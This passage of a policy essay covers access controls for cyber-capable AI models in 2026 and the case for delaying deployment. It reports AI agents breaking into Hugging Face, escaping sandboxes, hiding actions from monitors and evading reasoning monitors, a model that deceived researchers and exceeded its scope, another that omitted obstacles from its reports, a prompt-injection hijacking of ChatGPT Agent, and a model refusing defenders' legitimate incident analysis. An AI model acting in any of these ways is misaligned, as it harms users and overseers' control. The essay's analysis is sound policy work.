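- Startups and established suppliers that protect critical infrastructure get early access, and governments provide realistic test sites. This is a form of Promote Access.
- Most users get a model that blocks requests for exploits, while approved security researchers can log in to lift the block. This is Manage Access for a large group.
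- A small coalition of keystone defenders uses the model to test software before release and to speed up patching. This is also Manage Access, but for fewer users.
- Outsiders never touch the model. Its owner, perhaps a government, uses it to attack clients' systems with their permission and tells them what it found. This is Deny by Default.

The last scheme protects the model best, but the client has to let the owner into its most sensitive systems. If the owner is an intelligence agency, the client may also worry that the agency will keep some of the flaws for its own use.

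The biggest gap in the procedure is how strict a developer should be. The researchers offer a way to rank defenders but not a way to decide how far down the ranking to grant access. They admit that nobody has studied the likely attacks in enough detail to justify a particular level of restriction.

### Keeping the offensive agent in the laboratory

The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes confining an offensive agent to a controlled setting and releasing only what defenders learn from it, rather than choosing which people may use the agent.

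Under the plan, developers would test each version of an agent and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run. The agent would work only in audited cyber ranges with no open connection to the internet, and tamper-evident logs would record every tool it used. Developers would then use the records of its attacks to train separate agents that detect flaws, trace their causes and write patches, and only these defensive agents would leave the range.

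This would help defenders who could never pass a strict security check, since they would not need the dangerous model. But a defensive agent that is good at finding flaws in its owner's code will also find them in other people's. Separating defensive from offensive skills works better for writing exploits and moving through networks, which a patching agent can often do without.

The paper also argues that access controls fail once a model leaks or someone else builds an equally capable one. Confinement would therefore probably be temporary, allowing time for repairs much as selective access does. It also requires ranges that agents cannot escape, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be working in isolation.

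### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began giving selected defenders access to its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source projects. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

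Most of these partners are clearly keystone defenders. The launch announcement gave examples of what they might find, including a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It eventually wanted to release models of the same class at scale, but it first had to develop safeguards that would block their most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test them on a less risky Opus model. So the delay was meant to give defenders a head start and Anthropic time to work on the safeguards.

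On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors that were poorly represented in the first group. Many of the new organisations were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet security requirements before getting the model.

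Published counts of the members differ, seemingly because the often-quoted figure of 40 leaves out the eleven named partners. Those partners and the 40-odd others make up the "roughly 50" that Anthropic counted in June. The June group brought the total to about 200.

In the June announcement, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that means 200,000, Glasswing had reached only about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and adding 150 at a time would be too slow to reach the rest by then.

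### Fable 5 and the wider public

In its June announcement, Anthropic said it had not moved faster because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level skills to everyone. Yet a week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, 63 days after Glasswing began.

Anthropic withheld most of the cyber skills from Fable 5's users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the model's protections blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be blocked too. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which didn't have those blocks.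 Three days after the release, a US order led Anthropic to pause both models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

The proposal for differential access included a standard head start that developers would agree on, with 90 days for major software companies as an example. The partners' 63 days was short by that measure. But the public did not get the same capability as the partners, so how much of the head start remained after 9 June depended on how well the filters worked. Anthropic chose crude filters, which are easier to build than precise ones but also refuse legitimate requests from honest users.

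In August Anthropic gave more defenders a limited way to use Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from letting people steer a model directly, and that a user who can receive only a patch or an alert has far less opportunity to do harm. Customers of Claude Security, the company's code scanner, could have Mythos 5 search code they owned. They got a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms.

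The arrangement is close to what the position paper proposed, except that the strong model itself does the work behind a narrow interface. It depends on the scanner being able to identify whose code it is scanning, because a list of the code's flaws would be very useful to a thief who has copied it from a company.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Since April, Anthropic had also run a scheme that loosened restrictions on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. On 6 October it merged this scheme with Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which let security teams apply for the level that suits their work. All three tiers include the newest Mythos model. The table gives the rules as of early December from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

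| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight operating systems | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

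Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Newcomers must show that they are allowed to test systems such as power grids, not just that they operate them, and that Red Team Access would block something they need to do. Even this tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic tested how well the tiers separate defence from attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which has ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The model tried each challenge five times under each set of safeguards. Without verified access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access,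 they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, practically the same as 34 out of 50. On this test, the filters therefore don't reduce a red team's success rate. It also means Red Team Access relies almost entirely on Anthropic choosing the right people and monitoring what they do.

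The test is more limited evidence about Defense Access than it seems. Its challenges are attacks, which that tier does not permit, so the filters worked as intended when they blocked the 46 attempts. The test does not measure how often the same filters interrupt someone analysing malware during an incident, and Anthropic warns approved users that the filters will still block some permitted work. A fair test would measure both how often the filters allow attacks and how often they block permitted work.

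OpenAI's Daybreak tiers follow much the same pattern. The two companies started with opposite approaches, but by autumn both were taking applications from anyone who met published criteria.

### Developers as gatekeepers

Critics object that selective access gives AI companies power over the security market. Axios points out that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company that gets a strong model early can build products that its rivals cannot match, whether or not it was better than them before.

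Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome, because it sells Claude Security while deciding which other security companies may use its models and for what. A company in the verification programme needs separate approval for each service or product it offers customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model themselves. There are good security reasons for that rule, but it also protects Anthropic's business of selling direct access.

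Part of Anthropic's reply is that it does not want to do this alone. At Glasswing's launch, it suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be best placed to run such work in the medium term. The differential access researchers had similarly proposed that a third party could check applicants who compete with the developer. Eight months after the launch, Anthropic still runs the programme, with the US government involved in the top tier. Its published criteria improve on private lobbying, since applicants can see what evidence they need and can reapply after seven days. But the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and its guide describes no outside appeal.

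An outside body would need technical staff, the ability to decide quickly, and protection from the same lobbying. Until one exists, the practical alternatives to letting developers choose who gets access first are letting governments choose or not restricting access.

### Small and foreign defenders

A list that starts with the largest companies leaves out many of the weakest targets. Schools, small hospitals and water utilities attract attackers and have little money for security. The differential access researchers warned that strict schemes could widen the gap between well-protected and poorly protected organisations, because those that pass the checks are the ones that can already afford good protection.

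For example, under Anthropic's criteria, an independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however good their record. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs, among other things, a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. These are reasonable requirements for someone who wants a tool for attacking networks, but a talented newcomer may not be able to meet them.

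Anthropic replies that people can benefit from a model without using it. A hospital is safer when the maker of its software repairs a flaw, or when its security provider gets a better product. In August the company set up a fund with $35 million in credits for open-source security. On 8 October it announced its Cyber Mission, which introduced free regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure (Anthropic, 2026). In the same announcement, it acknowledged that Glasswing's many discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

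Giving selected defenders access first works well for flaws in shared software, but it helps less with a hospital's own faulty settings, which no upstream supplier can fix. The new programme for infrastructure comes closer to what defenders like hospitals need because it provides engineers as well as a model, but adding engineers is much harder than adding accounts.

Defenders outside the United States have a further worry, because an American company and the American government decide together who gets the highest tier. Glasswing admitted foreign members in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Anthropic has said that it wants to extend the programme's geographical reach much further. But ten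 days after the June expansion, the US order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A foreign bank that had built its defences around either model would have learned that its access depended on the US government as well as Anthropic.

### Access through a vendor

Selective access also fails if unauthorised people get in through one of the selected organisations. A group reportedly reached Mythos this way, using a vendor's legitimate access, so it did not need to steal the model's parameters or deceive Anthropic about its identity.

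The risk grows with the number of members. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so in a given year is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 22% for Glasswing's original 50 members and about 63% for 200. The real figures could be higher, because attackers will look for the weakest member, or lower if the security requirements are good.

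Anthropic's current rules cover part of this route. Members of the two upper tiers must confirm that they use phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks, and that they restrict outgoing network traffic. An organisation cannot simply share its access with outside testers, since the testing firm should apply in its own name. The caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many accounts an intruder could target. However, organisations attest to most of these controls themselves, so the protection depends on how well members follow the rules.

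Supporters of selective access can fairly answer that under wider release, the group could have opened an account instead of breaking in. Anthropic can also cut off a vendor once it discovers the problem. But if nobody notices the intrusion for weeks, the intruder could collect a list of unpatched flaws in software that the programme was meant to protect.

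## The case for lagging until the risks are understood

Supporters of waiting worry most about harms that nobody can undo. Anthropic can close an intruder's account, for example, but it cannot recover a list of unpatched flaws that the intruder has already copied. Supporters also argue that developers learn about a model while they wait, that security work gives AI agents the kind of access that makes their mistakes most damaging, and that competition pushes every company to move too soon. They would eventually let defenders use these models, but only after the developer knows how people could misuse a model and what it might do unprompted.

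### Why waiting can be worth its cost

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the economic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a tract of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness later. Preserving the land for now has an extra value, which economists call *quasi-option value*, because people can still develop it after they learn more, whereas they cannot restore the wilderness once it is developed. This gives even someone who cares only about the average outcome a reason to wait. The extra value disappears if nobody will learn anything in the meantime or if the step is easy to reverse.

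The case for waiting is strongest for models with open weights and weaker for models that stay on the developer's own servers. But delay can also do permanent damage. If criminals steal patient records from a hospital that is waiting for a better security tool, releasing the tool later will not recover them.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to whole economies in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to be dangerous, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows. If the possible damage rises in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Companies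 adopt too quickly when other people bear some of the damage.

The result about faster improvement fits cyber-capable models rather well, since the same skill makes them useful and dangerous. But the model behind it leaves out attackers who get an equivalent tool from someone else, and much of the disagreement about timing is about those attackers.

### A worked rule for deploying or waiting

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A developer can deploy a model now, or test it for one period and then deploy it unless the tests show that it is unsafe. Five quantities matter:

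- *b* is the benefit of using the model for one period, if it is safe.
- *D* is the irreversible loss if it is unsafe, after subtracting any good it does.
- *p* is the probability that it is unsafe.
- *s* is the share of unsafe models that a period of testing would catch.
- *r* is the chance that a rival causes the same harm even if this developer holds back.

Waiting sacrifices one period's benefit if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*b*. It prevents harm only if the model is unsafe, the tests catch it, and no rival does the same damage anyway. The expected saving is therefore *p* × *s* × (1 − *r*) × *D*. The developer should deploy now if the cost of waiting is greater than the saving:

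(1 − *p*)*b* > *ps*(1 − *r*)*D*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) and by *s*(1 − *r*)*D* gives the rule:

*p*/(1 − *p*) < *b*/((1 − *r*)*sD*)

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe. The table gives the limit on *p* when the harm from an unsafe model would be nine times the per-period benefit of a safe one (*b* = 1, *D* = 9).

| Share of unsafe models caught (*s*) | Chance a rival does the same harm (*r*) | Deploy now if *p* is below |
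|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 69% |

The rule assumes that a model is either safe or unsafe, that tests never reject a safe model, and that the loss is equally bad whether it happens now or a period later. It also assumes that the developer counts everyone's gains and losses, not just its own.

The wait under this rule need not be long. Suppose the developer thinks the model has a 25% chance of being unsafe, its tests would catch half of unsafe models, and no rival would do the same harm. Since 25% is above the 18% limit, it waits. If the model then passes the tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 14%, which is below the limit, so the developer should deploy it.

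The rule compares only deploying now with deploying slightly later. Worse tests therefore raise the limit, and under the rule a developer with useless tests should always deploy now, which looks perverse. A developer that thinks its model is probably dangerous, and has no way to find out, should also consider releasing a weaker version or nothing at all.

People who favour early and wide access mainly dispute *b* and *r*. They think defenders lose a lot each month, and that attackers will soon have equal models whatever one company does. Some also dispute *s*, because they expect to learn more from real use than from tests. Those who would start with selected defenders point out that *b* and *D* depend on the user. Apple can do a lot of good with a model while adding little risk, so the rule can favour releasing the model to Apple now and to the public later. Supporters of waiting think *p*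 and *D* are larger than developers admit, and that testing would catch enough unsafe models to justify the delay.

*r* also depends on the kind of harm. If a criminal can rent a similar model elsewhere, refusing to release one prevents little misuse. But if a company's own agent breaks into a customer's network, the harm to that customer is the same whether or not a rival's agent breaks into someone else's. For damage that a model does unprompted, *r* is often close to zero, so the argument that someone else will do it anyway is much weaker.

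### Competition between developers

Suppose two companies each have a model with a 25% chance of being unsafe and tests that catch half of such models. A company that is sure its rival will wait should also wait, because 25% is above the limit of 18%. If it sees an even chance that the rival will cause the same harm anyway, the limit rises to 31% and it should deploy. Deploying then confirms the other company's fear that its rival won't wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in this situation.

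A company that bears only part of the loss has a further reason to hurry. If it receives the whole benefit but bears a third of the damage, the highest risk it would accept is 40%, even if no rival would cause the same harm. The limit for society is still 18%.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories include senior executives, and they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. Signing the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down, and it deals more with AI that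 automates AI research than with the release of cyber-capable models.

After his company's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to "harden" against each new level of capability. On this view, a slower pace would give defenders time to make repairs. Supporters of early access hope to give them that time by providing models sooner.

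### Amodei's proposals

The most prominent call to slow down was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misdirected agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation for this personal forecast.

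Amodei's account of what developers could do with the extra time is more useful. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so there was little to learn from studying them. Current models can do both. In the worked rule, *s* was close to zero then and has since risen. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he had in mind, including more careful operations, more testing, and research into what happens inside the models.

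Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of models, not stopping their training. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed a law with five elements, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

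Developers can take this approach and still give defenders access to cyber-capable models. Anthropic opened Mythos to more security teams less than a month after the first essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them protects the public from misuse, but the developer keeps running ever stronger models in-house, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Slowing research reduces that danger too, but it delays better defensive tools as well as better weapons.

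Some critics find Amodei's plans too weak. thezvi asks why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and how the company would notice if it could not. He also argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Others doubt that rivals will wait. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

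### What developers held back in 2026

Developers did more than write about waiting. Within five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work that they could have continued.

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks in August | Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August |
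| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Stronger security and alignment work |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Work resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November |
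| Anthropic | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks | Start planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*. Agents get much of their practice in using computers from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests.

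OpenAI's 11-day pause in frontier model training in September is the best evidence that waiting yields information. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source components and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for the agents to escape undetected by its monitors.

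Outsiders benefited as well. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web's software, and could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, but released a new version only after hearing from OpenAI. The search that found the flaw used the models whose training OpenAI had paused, so a pause in training need not halt defensive work.

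After eleven days, the environments had still not been shown to be secure. In October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

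OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was nearly finished, which makes this a different kind of case. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder account, telling reporters that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These faults are serious in a security agent because its owner must know exactly what it has touched.

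The benefit of waiting for a successor is less clear. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a clear improvement on the model OpenAI shelved, but these results do not show that two more months of work made the Astra line better behaved than it was in September.

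Anthropic announced its latest delay and a new rule on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that under the rule, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. The blog Tech Trenches notes that research on safety and security is exempt, and that Anthropic is also keeping some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Withholding those models is the closest either company has come to lagging in deployment as well as development.

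Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the whole announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or can check when it starts. In October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading in November. OpenAI also launched two smaller GPT-6 models during its September pause. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

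Developers have shown that they can stop work for days or weeks and learn something useful, but not yet that they would accept a long delay to a major product while a rival goes ahead.

### Agents in the security team

Organisations that use AI agents for their own security must also decide how quickly to adopt them, and government agencies have given the clearest advice to go slowly. On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises that, until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment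 ahead of efficiency.

That advice is hard to follow in security work. An agent needs control over laptops to isolate an infected one, and access to login records to investigate a stolen password. That access becomes dangerous if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's machines. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, which may erase the record of an intrusion.

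*Prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, is a particular problem for security teams. An AI office assistant may come across such text occasionally, but a security agent reads phishing emails, malware and other material written by attackers all day. The guidance gives the example of a phishing email that causes the agent monitoring the mailbox to download malware.

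In July 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found two ordinary security flaws and at first thought other protections made them useless. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the agent itself. The full attack worked about half the time, and could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI has since fixed the flaws, so we can infer little about today's agents from that success rate. But if the testers had stopped earlier, they would have wrongly concluded that the flaws were useless to an attacker.

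False alarms cause more routine trouble. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Adam Pennington, who oversees a widely used catalogue of attack techniques at the research organisation MITRE, told a security conference that year that they had always been a problem when defenders used machine learning. In the same report, the researcher Paul McCarty says that AI gives him more good material to examine but makes him work harder than ever. He advises teams to test any malware-detection rules that a model writes. Neither man gave an error rate. As a rough comparison, OpenAI's agents could not trigger about a quarter of the flaws they reported in the Linux search with GPT-6 Cyber.

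Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a security team, because attacks are rare among ordinary events. Suppose an agent checks 100,000 events a day, of which ten are part of an attack, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms for at most ten real ones. These waste analysts' time if the agent only sends reports, but if it disconnects a machine after every alarm, it could shut down a hospital ward's computers when there is no attack.

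An agent can also do damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. The agencies warn that an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates, because updates require restarts. Their examples are hypothetical, and the guidance contains no estimate of how often such things happen.

The remedies are mostly familiar from managing people. An organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, prevent agents from altering logs, and give them more freedom gradually. Agents should stop and ask when they are uncertain. People should decide in advance which actions need human approval, such as resetting a system or deleting important records, rather than leaving the agent to judge.

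The same agencies do not tell defenders to avoid frontier AI. A week before the joint guidance, NCSC-NZ's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, suggested that developers use frontier models to check their code before release. The worked rule explains this combination of advice. For an organisation's own agent, *r* is close to zero, but the organisation can choose how large the possible loss, *D*, is. With *b* = 1 and tests that catch half of the problems, the limit on *p* is 18% if *D* is 9 and 67% if *D* is 1. An agent that can rewrite firewall rules across a hospital is closer to the first case, so its deployment should wait, while one that reads a copy of the code and suggests changes is closer to the second.

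### Defenders who cannot wait

Waiting leaves defenders exposed if attackers do not wait too. The security company CrowdStrike saw attacks that used AI rise by 89% in a year, according to Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue*. Axios found security chiefs with large new budgets who were still debating what to buy and how to govern AI, months after Mythos Preview had made them aware of the danger. An organisation can always find one more question to study, so a rule of waiting until the risks are understood gives it an excuse to do nothing.

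A developer's caution can hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found when its staff tried to analyse the July attack with an American frontier model. The model's safeguards made it refuse to help, and the staff had to use a Chinese open model instead. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy adviser, describes the incident in an interview with Tews (2026), *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* The refusal did nothing to stop the attackers, which were another American company's agents.

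This is a strong argument against refusing help to people responding to an attack. But the staff only needed to understand what had already happened, and a developer could allow that work early while still withholding the capabilities that would help someone start a new attack.

Defenders can also do a good deal without the newest model. New Zealand's agency recommends frequent patching, dividing networks into separate parts, removing unused software and requiring a second login check. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that frontier developers lead people to expect an "AI easy button" that does not exist, and that companies should start with detection, incident response and repairs.

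The agencies' demand for human approval is harder to defend when attackers move quickly. Pennington said that some intruders now steal data and spread through a network before defenders can respond. An agent that must wait for approval before it disconnects a laptop may act too late. The agencies recommend sorting actions by how easily people can undo them, which partly solves this problem. An organisation could let the agent disconnect ordinary laptops without approval, since staff can reconnect them in minutes, but require approval before it wipes a server or shuts down medical equipment.

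The case for waiting also weakens with time, because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind and *r* rises with every month that a developer holds back. At *r* = 0.9, the example's limit is 69%, so waiting to prevent misuse makes sense only for a model that is probably unsafe. A short delay to find and repair faults, like OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, fits easily within those four to seven months. If a single company held its model back for a year, attackers would probably get a similar one first. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require other developers to slow down too, including the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights.

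## Whether defenders can repair software before attackers catch up

A *head start* is the time between when defenders first get access to a capability and when attackers get access to an equivalent one. It protects people only if defenders repair flaws, and users install the repairs, before it ends. In 2026 the head start seems to have lasted between four and seven months. Some large software companies repaired many flaws in that time, while open-source maintainers fell further behind.

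### How long the head start lasts

The best available measure of defenders' head start is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, since anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with older closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, then looked for the closed models with the most similar success rates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

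The gap was wider on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was itself behind the frontier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulated networks, and because a model may stall there through poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

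Other estimates fall in much the same range. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a general index, on which open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. That index covers far more than hacking, and general estimates vary. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind. For offensive cyber tasks alone, Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest figure, from October. On Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits.

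An average lag is a poor guide to how soon open models will catch up after a sudden jump. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match that jump. The first serious test came within five months, on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

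Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Attackers could therefore download it about 140 days after Project Glasswing began. Epoch's broader index, however, put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the frontier, about level with models from January or February, so it had probably not caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The head start was therefore probably over by September for browser exploits, but it may have continued for some other skills.

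Weeks earlier, the lag in building exploits looked much larger. According to The Decoder, CAISI scored Kimi K3, the best open model of July, at 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The scores include credit for progress towards an exploit, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's counts. But anyone who had planned repairs around Kimi K3's performance would have expected more time than they got.

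Defenders can lose their head start early if someone steals a closed model, a public model has weak safeguards, or a partner is careless. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos through one such partner, a vendor.

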